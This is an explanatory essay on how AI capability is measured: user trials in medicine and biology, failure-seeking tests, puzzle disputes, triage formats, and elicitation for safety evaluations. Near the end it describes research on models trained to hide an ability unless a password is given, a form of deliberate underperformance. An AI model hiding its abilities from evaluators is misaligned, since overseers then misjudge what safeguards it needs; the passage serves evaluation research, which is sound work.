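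The comparison with the control group doesn't have these problems, because everyone faced the same scenarios and was scored the same way. But none of the participants were ill; they earned £2.25 for imagining symptoms they had read about. A real patient can answer questions about her own pain and has a much stronger reason to get the answer right, though she may also be frightened or in a hurry.

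Tests without human participants would have missed the problem. Bean and colleagues collected 236 relevant questions from a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, and the models' scores on them poorly predicted how participants did. In several cases, models scored above 80 per cent on the exam questions while participants scored below 20 per cent. The researchers also had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61 per cent of the time, far more often than people did, and they did poorly on different scenarios.

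Users with some medical training seem to get much more out of a model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5 per cent of cases, compared with 32.4 per cent for those without one. These percentages aren't comparable with those from the British trial, which used different cases and scoring. But medical students know which findings to report and can recognise a good suggestion, the two things the British participants found hardest.

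### A gap between models that users narrow

A strong model's lead over a weak one may shrink when people use them, if people fail to draw out much of what the strong model knows. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) tested this in *ChatBench* by comparing GPT-4o with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b on 396 multiple-choice questions about mathematics, physics and moral judgment from a widely used benchmark. For each question they measured how often the model was right alone, how often people were right alone, and how often people were right after chatting with the model. Their main study had 650 participants, who earned ten cents for each correct answer.

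When the models answered alone, GPT-4o scored 25 percentage points higher than the small model. The difference fell to 9 points when people went straight to the chatbot, and to 5 when they first tried each question themselves.

The gap between the two models narrowed when people used them, because GPT-4o's results fell and the small model's rose. People using GPT-4o did worse than the model alone on 57 per cent of the questions and better on 15 per cent. With the small model, they did worse on 39 per cent and better on 44 per cent. The small model made more mistakes, and people caught some of them. People also did better with a chatbot than on their own. Among those who tried a question first, the chatbot's help corrected 54 per cent of their wrong answers and made only 10 per cent of their right answers wrong.

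Chang and colleagues examined questions that a model always got right alone but a user got wrong. GPT-4o had given the right answer in only 36 per cent of these conversations, no clear answer in 43 per cent and a wrong answer in 21 per cent. Most of the failures therefore occurred before the user had a correct answer to accept or reject. People often asked a related question instead of the one in front of them, or left out a number that the calculation needed. In the medical trial, many more of the failures came after the model had made a good suggestion, probably because a mathematics question has one answer, whereas a headache has several possible causes.

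The benchmark was also a poor guide to which questions people would get right. Across questions, the correlation between the model's accuracy alone and people's accuracy with its help was about 0.45. If the two had differed only by chance, it would have been about 0.9. A correlation of 0.45 means that one accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the other. Only 34 per cent of conversations went the way a benchmark assumes, with the user copying out the question more or less exactly, the model answering, and the user submitting that answer. (GPT-4o did the sorting of conversations, so these shares are approximate.)

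Part of the mismatch comes from how researchers test models. When Chang and colleagues made the models reply with a single letter, as many benchmarks do, the scores differed from people's results by 21 points on average. When the models could answer freely, the difference fell to 10. The comparison is fair because every condition used the same questions, but the researchers chose those questions and told people to answer them. A person with a problem of her own might describe it better, because she knows why she is asking, or worse, because she has no printed question to copy.

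People can get more from a model than it can do alone. In *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026), models that looked things up in a collection of documents answered more accurately with a person's help than without it. The smaller models gained most, and the gap between a medium-sized model and a large one closed. A better model can also keep its lead when people use it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), 162 people each worked on three tasks with one of six models, after reading a web page that described the model accurately, oversold it or undersold it. The quality of the work depended on the model's actual capability. People's opinions of the model depended more on whether it had met their expectations, and those who had read the page that oversold it still had a higher opinion of it afterwards.

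### Novices in a laboratory

A model consulted at a laboratory bench gets even less information, because the user has to put what is in front of her into words or pictures. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a set of biology tasks. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models of mid-2025. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being randomly assigned to a group.

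Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Experts and practised forecasters had expected 27 and 12 per cent. The people with AI did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was on a task where 68.8 per cent of them succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without AI. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, but the range around that estimate, 0.74 to 2.62, includes a modest harm as well as a large benefit.

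The trial is weak evidence that AI made no difference. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. It is better evidence against a very large effect. The researchers also warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case, since later models, better tools and more practised users could all produce a larger effect.

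Forty per cent of the people with AI never uploaded a picture, though the models could interpret images. In the one task with enough successes to check, however, people who used the models more or uploaded more pictures did no better. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to hold a pipette.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by a different team, had a very different result. Novices worked on difficult biology problems at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts working without AI on three of the four benchmarks that had figures for experts. The models alone often did better still, so a novice who passed on the question and copied out the reply might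 have scored higher than one who tried to contribute.

When a problem is already written down, even a novice can give the model all of it and get most of the benefit. But a patient has to decide which symptoms to mention, and a beginner in a laboratory may not know that something has gone wrong, let alone how to describe it.

### Newer models

The three models in the medical trial and the two in *ChatBench* are now old. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but did not know whether ordinary users would benefit.

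Newer models ask more questions, which is one reason to expect some improvement. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) gave three models available in July 2026 vague messages like those a patient might send. One said only that the writer was throwing up and might have food poisoning. Later messages revealed that the writer had diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection, which can be life-threatening. In 8 of 12 conversations (four cases with each of three models), the first reply asked at least three questions that would help determine how urgent the problem was. But in 9 of the 12 it also gave self-care advice before the patient had answered anything, and a patient might have followed that advice without replying.

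A short instruction to ask first and advise later reduced the nine to none, but it did not reliably get the models to ask the most important question. In the vomiting case, only one of the three models given the instruction asked at the start about long-term illness or medication. Hua and colleagues ran each scripted case once, with no real patients, so the numbers illustrate the problem but don't measure how common it is.

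*Beyond Ideal Instruction* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) simulated imperfect users on a larger scale. It tested 19 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on tasks such as making bookings and changing records with software tools. When the simulated user gave clear instructions, five leading commercial models succeeded 43 per cent of the time on average. When the user left out details, the figure fell to 23.5 per cent. Contradictory or rambling instructions reduced success by less, and rudeness by less still. The researchers also had GPT-5.4 sort 1,000 real chatbot conversations, and it found such faults in 22.6 per cent, most often missing details.

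These results show that vague requests still cause trouble for models from 2026, but the simulation may exaggerate how much. Some failures occurred because models stopped to wait for clarification that a real user could have supplied. In the British trial, simulation understated the problem, as simulated patients did much better than people.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes the largest recent test with real users, a trial offered to 5,960 adults in the United States through Google's health app. To test the effect of how a company sets up its chatbot, the trial compared a chatbot with minimal instructions to two versions of an agent that led people step by step through preparing for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive, better suited to the patient, and about as safe.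 People who used the agents were more likely to feel prepared and to know what they wanted to ask. This suggests a system can take over some of the work of describing the problem. It doesn't show that more people would reach a correct conclusion about their health, because the trial measured the quality of the preparation and how people felt about it, and had no group without AI.

In METR's pilot, people worked faster with a newer model, which shows that users can benefit from a better model. But they were technical people working on a well-defined problem with a measurable result. Repeating the British trial with a model from 2026 would show whether the same holds for people asking about medical symptoms such as a headache.

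### What people ask for, and which model answers

Most people never give a chatbot a problem hard enough to show the limits of what it can do. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports from OpenAI's data that practical advice now makes up 28.1 per cent of requests, writing 21 per cent and help with computer programming 4.6 per cent. The programming share may be low partly because programmers have moved to specialised tools. According to IT之家's *OpenAI披露ChatGPT全球10亿用户画像* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's figures, people at work are more than twice as likely as others to have ChatGPT carry out a task or produce something. Outside work, people mostly ask for information and explanations. Almost any model can tell a user how long to boil an egg, so a good answer doesn't show whether the newest one could spend a day rebuilding a piece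 of software.

Few users pay for the strongest versions. Sostav's *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying subscribers by December 2026 and 1.2 billion weekly users, so roughly one in twelve pays. *A handful of American households pay for AI* (Bisaha, 2026) reports that only 3 per cent of US households pay for any AI for personal use, a figure that excludes subscriptions employers buy.

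Free versions still limit what people see, but less than they used to. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Drops ChatGPT Limits for Free Users and Upgrades Paid Tiers* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI gave free users unlimited text chats and gave subscribers on two of its paid plans an option for more reliable answers. *ChatGPT付费用户5000万多吗？*, by the Chinese technology writer 数码速览 (2026), adds that free users got a newer default model and a button that makes it reason for longer before answering. A free user in late 2026 may well have a better model than the participants in the medical trial did, but she gets the longer reasoning only if she knows what the button does and thinks to press it.

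People may pay for capabilities they don't use. OpenAI's *Ending the capability overhang* reports that, among people on the same monthly plan, the heaviest users (at the 95th percentile) used seven times as much of the models' extended reasoning as the median user, and nearly three times as much per message. People who use the systems more often also seem more likely to try their features. VentureBeat's *OpenAI report reveals a 6x productivity gap* describes a survey of business customers' use in which only 1 per cent of daily users had never tried reasoning or search, a much smaller share than among occasional users. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use the product for more kinds of task over time.

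### Whether an ability counts if users can't reach it

OpenAI calls the difference between what its models can do and what people do with them a capability overhang. In *AI for human agency*, the company argues that people who use the most advanced features across more tasks can produce more valuable work. On this view, most people underestimate the systems and would get much more from them if they learned how.

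The usage figures don't establish that ordinary users leave a system's abilities unused. A person who asks for recipes and help with birthday messages doesn't need seven times as much reasoning. Heavy users may produce more because they have more demanding jobs. OpenAI also earns money when people use its products more. The experiments are better evidence. Medical students got a great deal out of a language model, the persona prompt made GPT-4.5 far better at passing as human, and a short instruction changed how models opened a medical conversation. When a small change to the prompt or the user's knowledge makes such a difference, the model already had the ability.

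The opposing view is that a health service shouldn't count a correct diagnosis as a medical capability if patients can't obtain it. Bean and colleagues take a position close to this view, and concluded that none of the three models they tested was ready for direct patient care. Their control group makes the view hard to rebut, because a health service that replaced its website with one of these chatbots would have left people less likely to identify what was wrong with them, even if the chatbot could diagnose the condition on its own.

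If capability always depends on stated conditions, the two sides are describing different conditions, and the decision being made determines which set matters. A health service choosing a chatbot for the public needs to know how it performs with ordinary patients. A company trying to improve the chatbot needs to know that the model can already identify the patient's illness, so it can work on the questions the chatbot asks instead of its medical knowledge. For people worried about misuse, what matters is what a determined and skilled person could obtain, which is why evaluators put so much effort into elicitation.

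People who fail to draw out an ability don't necessarily think less of the system. In the medical trial, participants who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend language models for medical questions. They had done worse than the control group at naming a relevant condition, but nobody had told them. In the laboratory trial, where failure was obvious, people with AI came to think it less helpful over the weeks, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

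A user can therefore overestimate what people get from a system while underestimating what it can do. Suppose a participant in the GPT-4o group believed that the chatbot would lead people like her to a relevant condition 70 per cent of the time. She would be overestimating their success rate by more than 35 percentage points. If she also believed that the model could do no better than 70 per cent with a full description of the case, she would be underestimating it by about 25 points.

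## Tests designed to find failures

Suppose the property firm replaces its chatbot with a better one, which gets the break date wrong in 1 per cent of leases. If its mistakes are independent of one another, the chance of seeing at least one in *n* leases is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

where p is the failure rate. The manager, who tries ten leases, has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing a mistake. The compliance officer, who tries 200, has about an 87 per cent chance. She will probably tell her colleagues that the new chatbot gets the dates right, and he will probably tell them that it gets some wrong. Both observations are accurate, but neither gives the failure rate.

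Counting helps only if the sample is large enough. Ten correct dates in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26 per cent, since a chatbot that bad would still get all ten right about one time in twenty. After 200 correct dates, the same limit falls to 1.5 per cent. If the true rate is 1 per cent and the manager happens to see one mistake in her ten leases, she will estimate it at 10 per cent. The officer can expect about two mistakes in 200. If he reports both the number of mistakes and the number of dates he checked, his colleagues can work out roughly the right rate.

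Testers rarely sample at random anyway. The officer goes straight to the leases that a side letter has amended, because those gave trouble before. Say that one lease in twenty has a side letter, and that the chatbot fails on 15 per cent of them. Ten such leases give him an 80 per cent chance of finding a mistake. To get from his figure to a general one, he needs to know how common each kind of lease is:

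overall failure rate = Σ (share of leases of that kind × failure rate on that kind).

Leases with side letters account for 0.05 × 0.15, or 0.75 percentage points, of the chatbot's 1 per cent failure rate, so the officer has found the source of three-quarters of its mistakes. A random sample of 200 leases would have included only about ten with side letters, and probably one or two of these mistakes. His search is a much better way to find what needs fixing, but taking 15 per cent as the general failure rate would overstate it by a factor of fifteen.

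Testing a model on a single task can also take many trials. Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, gave ChatGPT Codex 5.2 the same job 20 times. It came from a 2016 competition in which statisticians wrote a program to estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 datasets they could not see. Three of the model's programs did not run. Eight did about as well as the mid-ranked entries in the competition, and none matched the best human entries. Five were badly wrong, two of them by more than 100 billion standard deviations. Someone who asked only once could have formed a very different opinion of the model depending on which program they got. Modest errors may be more harmful than the biggest ones, because they could go unnoticed, while nobody would believe such a huge effect.

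### How testers look for failures

One common method is to alter a problem that may have been in the model's training data. Data from much of the internet probably includes many published tests and their answers. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a possible sign of this in an American mathematics competition for schools. People did better on the 2025 test than on the 2024 one, but models did worse, perhaps because the older questions were in their training data. If a tester changes the names and numbers in a familiar problem, a memorized answer no longer fits. The changes should not also make the problem harder. In a question about a lease, changing the notice period from six months to nine keeps the difficulty about the same, but changing it to 120 working days adds a counting problem.

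Another method is to add a detail that should not change the answer. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) described patients to OpenAI's health service and asked how urgently each needed care. In some versions, the patient added a remark, such as that a friend thought it was nothing serious. In borderline cases, the recommendation shifted 13.3 per cent of the time with such a remark and 3.3 per cent without one. The remarks clearly influenced the system but seldom made its advice unsafe, since 30 of the 32 shifts that followed a remark stayed within the range that doctors had accepted in advance. The patient's race and sex made no significant difference, although the margins of error were too wide to rule out an important one.

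The most direct method is to select questions that a model got wrong. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, describe the usual procedure, called adversarial filtering. Researchers gather candidate questions, often from paid online workers, run one or more models on them, and keep those a model fails. Bowman and Dahl agree that ordinary benchmarks had serious faults, but object that scores on a filtered set are hard to interpret.

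A test built from one model's mistakes can make that model look worse than an equally good one. If models A and B each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, their mistakes are unrelated, and a tester keeps only the 100 questions that A got wrong, A will score zero on those questions and B about 90 per cent. If both models had made exactly the same mistakes, both would score zero, and a reader who saw only the scores might conclude that neither could do the task at all. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) distinguishes difficulty from fairness in its title.

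Filtering also raises the proportion of faulty questions. Suppose 20 of the original 1,000 questions have a wrong answer in the key, and a model makes mistakes on 80 of the other 980. Its answers will also differ from the key on nearly all of the faulty 20, so the filtered set contains about 100 questions, of which about a fifth are faulty, compared with one in fifty in the full set.

Bowman and Dahl would rather repair ordinary benchmarks. They want a benchmark to cover the full range of relevant language, have consistent answers, contain enough questions to detect real differences between systems, and discourage harmful biases. A test set filtered to remove what a model has already mastered covers that range poorly, but it is still a good source of faults to fix.

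### Failures that come from the test

Language models became notorious for miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry". They process text in chunks called tokens, and *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) points out that this word may reach a model as "str", "aw" and "berry". If a model never receives the separate letters, its miscount is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning.

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), Chaz Firestone argues that this kind of failure does not necessarily mean the machine lacks the underlying competence. According to the summary in *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision*, he thinks a fair comparison requires experimenters to limit machines like humans, limit humans like machines, and adapt the task to whoever is taking it. In practice, comparisons often favour people. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that human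 participants may get instructions, practice trials and attention checks, while the model gets the question without any preparation.

The argument can be put in terms of odds. Let the odds be those that a system lacks an ability. After a failure,

new odds = old odds × Pr(failure | lacks the ability) / Pr(failure | has the ability).

Suppose a system is equally likely to have or lack an ability, and would always fail the test without it. If a system with the ability would fail only 5 per cent of the time, one failure raises the probability that the system lacks the ability from 50 to 95 per cent. If an awkward test format would make even an able system fail 80 per cent of the time, one failure raises that probability only to 56 per cent.

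This distinction can become an all-purpose excuse, since a defender can blame any failure on the format. Such a claim deserves belief only if somebody can test it by removing the supposed obstacle, keeping the task the same, and seeing whether the failure goes away. The distinction also has to apply to successes. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* gives the example of a student who passes by cheating and one who knows the subject but fails from anxiety. It objects that researchers who study language models use the distinction almost entirely to discount good results, whereas psychologists who study people use it both ways. One way to check a success is to ask for the rule behind it. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), researchers classified by hand the rules that people and models gave for their answers to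 abstract puzzles.

Two recent disputes show how much work it takes to tell a failure of ability from a failure of the test.

### Apple's puzzles

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple studied how reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, perform as a problem grows. The researchers chose four puzzles whose size they could adjust. Most of the argument was about two of them.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a spare peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks take 31 moves, 8 take 255 and 10 take 1,023. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and an actor may be with another actor's agent only if their own agent is there too.

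The researchers analysed 25 attempts by each model at each puzzle size, mainly comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without long written reasoning. A program checked every move and marked an answer wrong if any move was illegal. The ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models on small puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, the accuracy of both fell to almost zero. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. Giving them the step-by-step method made hardly any difference. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might be meeting fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

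*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply to Apple's paper written mostly by Anthropic's Claude Opus, attributed the failures to the tests. The clearest fault was in River Crossing, where Apple had marked models wrong for failing to solve versions with six or more pairs. Those versions have no solution when the boat holds only three people. Lawsen argued that models stopped early on the Tower of Hanoi because the lists of moves were so long, and cited one output that ended with a remark about not making the answer too long. Several models did very well when asked for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, but Lawsen ran too few trials to give a reliable success rate.

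Shojaee and colleagues answered their critics in an appendix. They dropped the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, but pointed out that most models had already failed with three, where the solution takes only 11 moves. On the Tower of Hanoi, they replied that models collapsed at sizes well within their length limits, and that with 8 disks the first wrong move came around move 40 of 255. They also rejected letting models use programs, because standard code for these puzzles is probably in the training data, so a model that produces it may only be reproducing memorized code. This is also a reasonable objection to Lawsen's test.

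A constant rate of small slips can't explain the collapse, even though one wrong move spoils the whole answer. If a model gets each move right with probability q, it completes *m* moves with probability qᵐ. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with 5 disks. If we take that as 95 per cent, q is about 0.998, which would give the model a 66 per cent chance with 8 disks. But accuracy with 8 disks was close to zero for most models, and 18 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. The models must therefore have become less reliable at each move as the puzzle grew.

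Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, removed the suspected obstacles, as the argument about competence calls for. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran every version ten times. For the Tower of Hanoi, they gave the model the current position, asked for only the next few moves, and repeated this from each new position. Each answer was short, but the model still failed at around 8 disks. In River Crossing, they used only solvable versions, and the model reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four.

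The 100-pair result is less impressive than it sounds because the boat has four places. Two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back, repeating this until everyone is over, and nobody is ever separated from their agent. The model had much more trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences work. But it found the puzzles with a boat for two easy, and Apple used a boat that size for its three-pair version. The early failures that Shojaee and colleagues fell back on were therefore not common to all reasoning models of the time.

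Failures on the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs should not lower anyone's estimate of the models' abilities. The Tower of Hanoi failure is better evidence, because it persisted when the researchers removed the need for a long answer. It shows that these models were bad at carrying out a long, exact procedure in text. That is a reason to worry for someone who needs a model to follow a long procedure without a program. It matters less to someone who needs the 1,023 moves for 10 disks, because the model can write a program that produces them in a second. Neither result shows whether the models could reason in general.

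### Triage by letter

ChatGPT Health opened to the public on 7 January 2026. Between 9 and 11 January, Ramaswamy and colleagues gave it 60 written cases, each in 16 versions, and collected 960 answers. For each version, it had to choose A (stay at home), B (see a doctor within weeks), C (see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours) or D (go to an emergency department now). Three doctors had used clinical guidelines to set the correct answers.

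The system underestimated the urgency in 33 of 64 answers about emergencies (52 per cent), the result that drew attention. Those 64 answers came from only four written cases, which covered just two conditions. A serious asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The other condition was diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. A reviewer remarked in the journal's *Peer Review File* that the system had not really faced 960 separate tests, since most of the variations hardly changed its answers.

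After an earlier round of review, the researchers had added four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction, and ChatGPT Health got all 128 answers right. Pooling the two sets would lower the error rate from 52 to 17 per cent, though the system may have changed in the weeks between them. Neither figure is the error rate for emergencies in general, because the cases were not a random sample of the emergencies people bring to a chatbot. The results suggest that the system recognised classic emergencies but was weaker when the danger lay in how the illness was likely to develop.

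The test also used an unusual format, in which the prompt told the system to use only the information in the message, ask no questions, and choose a lettered answer. OpenAI said the study did not reflect how people typically use the product, according to Pulse, a British magazine for family doctors. A reviewer had raised much the same point before publication. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that they had chosen fixed answers so that others could reproduce the scoring, and they added the limitation to the paper. They also argued that their cases were an easy test, since real patients leave out information.

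Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tried to measure the effect of evaluation format. They began with 17 cases of their own and five general models. On the asthma case, GPT-5.2 chose the letter for emergency care in 4 of 25 runs, but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 of 25 with letters to all 25 in its own words. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats. In an early version of the paper, they concluded from such results that the format, not the models' capability, drove the failures.

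Their second study was closer to the original and had a different result. It tested six models on the 60 published cases in four formats, keeping the medical facts the same in each format. Two language models converted the prose answers into letters, and a doctor checked a sample.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Answers in the accepted range, all cases | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|---|
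| Original, with the exam-style instructions | Letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original, without those instructions | Prose | 80.6% | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Prose | 78.7% | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter | 84.4% | 21% |

This time, letting the models answer freely made them look worse. Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdrew the broader claim and said in a revised title that capability was not the only cause.

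Much of the difference came from converting advice into a letter. When the models replied in prose to the patient's wording, every answer to an emergency that was scored as not urgent enough still advised the patient to be seen the same day, which is more urgent than C suggests. For ketoacidosis with no test results, the models typically told the patient to check her glucose and ketones at once, to be seen today, and to go to an emergency department if the readings were high or she could not take them. The judges scored this advice as C, but when the models had to answer the same message with a letter, they chose D every time. The design cannot separate the effect of changes in the advice from the effect of changes in the scoring.

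The replication could not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in Australia, so it can't rule out that ChatGPT Health rates emergencies too low. The fairest comparison uses the plain version of the four emergency cases. ChatGPT Health rated one of the four too low and the six models did so in 17 per cent of their answers, which is too little evidence to say which was safer. The models usually rated the asthma case without test results below D in every format, so that result doesn't depend on the letters. But the doctor who checked the answers thought D was the wrong label for this case, which would make the result a disagreement between doctors rather than a failure of the models.

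A conditional answer may be good advice for a patient who has a glucose meter and reads to the end, but it is riskier for one who stops halfway. In the British medical trial, people using chatbots often failed to use a correct suggestion the chatbot had given them. Scoring a letter or a single message doesn't test what happens next. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose cases with scripted replies, so that the model can ask questions before anyone scores its advice.

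In a later study, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which used questions about breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that was not urgent enough in 4 of 50 high-risk answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. The choice of model can therefore make a large difference on the same questions. The figures don't show how much the technology has improved since January, because the cases and scoring differ from those in earlier tests.

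### How quickly a failure goes out of date

Test results describe a system as it was when tested. Ramaswamy and colleagues collected their main results over three days, and note that updates may change how ChatGPT Health behaves. Fraile Navarro and colleagues expect the percentages to change with new versions of the models they tested, but regard the effect of the format as the lasting result.

The puzzle results are also out of date. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro both came out in 2025, so their trouble with 8 disks doesn't show what models can do with the puzzle at the end of 2026. But six pairs cannot cross the river in a boat for three, so marking a new model wrong for failing to get them across would repeat the same mistake.

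### When a failure should lower a general estimate

*Just aware enough* (2026) cites a definition of capability by Harding and Sharadin. A model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tries" under appropriate conditions. On this definition, a wrong answer is evidence against a capability only if the conditions were appropriate and the failure was more than an occasional lapse. The compliance officer should have good reason to think both are true before he lowers his general opinion of the chatbot because of a wrong date.

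- Does the task have a right answer, and is his answer the right one? River Crossing with six pairs fails this check, and the asthma case may fail it.
- Does the mistake recur when he runs the same lease again? One bad run in twenty says something about reliability but little about whether the chatbot can do the task.
- Does it survive a change of format that leaves the task alone? He could ask for the date in a sentence instead of a table cell, or in two steps instead of one.
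- Would a competent person do better under the same conditions? If trainee solicitors also get the date wrong from the same pasted text, the fault may lie in the text.
- Does he know how he came to find it, and how common such leases are? Without this he cannot turn his result into a rate.
- Is it the version that the firm uses now, with the settings that the firm uses?

If everyone in the firm asks for dates in a table, and the chatbot makes mistakes only in tables, the officer should lower his estimate of how well it does in the firm, but he has no reason to lower his estimate of what it could do if people asked for a different format.

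The weighted average determines how far the officer should lower his estimate. Suppose he believed that the chatbot was right 99 per cent of the time, and then finds a new fault that always produces a wrong date and affects one lease in fifty. His estimate should fall to about 97 per cent. If the fault affects one lease in a thousand, his estimate should fall by only a tenth of a percentage point, however foolish the mistake looks. But if a tenant's solicitor can word a side letter to trigger the fault, its rarity in the files doesn't protect the firm. The officer should then greatly lower his estimate of how the chatbot does on hard inputs, but barely change his estimate for ordinary leases.

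## Tests designed to draw out a system's full ability

Searching for weaknesses can lead testers to underestimate a system, a mistake that safety evaluators have particular reason to avoid. According to Shah and colleagues, Google DeepMind typically uses a low score on a dangerous capability evaluation to argue that a model can't give a criminal serious help, and so needs no safeguards against that kind of misuse. If the score is low only because the testers prompted the model badly, the company will release a dangerous model without those safeguards. If the score is too high, the company will add unnecessary safeguards.

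Evaluators try to find the most a model can do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's policy of approximating everything that an adversary could extract from a model. The company tests with the highest settings and the best available scaffolds, which are software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. It also uses a version of the model that almost never refuses requests on safety grounds, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it.

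### From a better prompt to further training

Suppose the property firm hires a specialist to find out how well its chatbot could do on the compliance officer's hardest leases. She would probably start with the prompt, because it is easy to change. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists prompts that break a task into parts among its techniques. She might first ask for every document that changes the notice period, in date order, and then for the break date. In another case, adding a page of instructions changed GPT-4.5 from a poor imitator of people into a very good one.

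Next she could add examples, such as three difficult leases with the dates worked out. Examples help most with a model that hasn't been trained to follow instructions. METR (2024) put a demonstration of the expected behaviour into the prompt when testing a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet trained to be an assistant.

Testers then add tools. With a calendar, the chatbot doesn't have to count working days, and with a search function it can find a schedule that nobody pasted in. A scaffold organises the work. The simplest kind, called ReAct, has the model take an action, look at the result and choose another action until it finishes. METR's most elaborate scaffold in 2024 generated eight possible actions at every step and took the one that a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, scored highest. Extra machinery can also lower performance, as it did with two publicly available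 scaffolds that METR tried, which did noticeably worse than its own basic one with the same model.

The specialist can also let the chatbot reason for longer before it answers, or have it answer many times. Testers usually measure both by the number of tokens the model reads and writes. In one long attempt, the model can notice a mistake and go back, while several short attempts let it start fresh each time.

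Further training is the most expensive method. The specialist might collect a thousand leases, have a solicitor mark the right date in each, and train the model on them. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) compared this with cheaper methods on models that researchers had trained to hide a known ability unless the prompt contained a password. Further training worked best at bringing out the ability without the password. In ordinary cases nobody knows beforehand what a model can do, and training on a thousand marked leases may teach the chatbot something new as well as reveal what it could already do.

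METR's experiment gives some idea of how much developers and outside testers each add. On 195 tasks, such as fixing a faulty server, the raw GPT-4 model succeeded 5 per cent of the time. After further training by OpenAI, the June 2023 version reached 30 per cent with the same basic scaffold. METR's better tools and its rating model raised this to 38 per cent, a gain that could have been chance. The first gain may be somewhat overstated, because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. Still, the developer had done most of the elicitation before any outsider began. AISI cites research in which elicitation techniques improved a model about as much as five to twenty times more computing power in training would have.

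### Repeated attempts

The pass@k score is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) traces it to HumanEval, a benchmark of programming problems. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that solves a task 5 per cent of the time has a 40 per cent chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts and a 92 per cent chance in fifty. An evaluator who ran the task only once would most likely record a failure.

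The formula gives too high a score when attempts tend to fail together. Suppose the chatbot averages 5 per cent on 100 hard leases because it has an even chance on ten of them and no chance on the other ninety. With fifty attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve the ten and none of the others, so its true score is 10 per cent, not the 92 per cent the formula gives. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that putting an average success rate into the formula gives an upper bound. In the data they examined, repeated attempts at the same problem were very nearly independent, and almost all the error came from mixing easy problems with hard ones. An evaluator can avoid this error by calculating pass@k for each task and then averaging the results.

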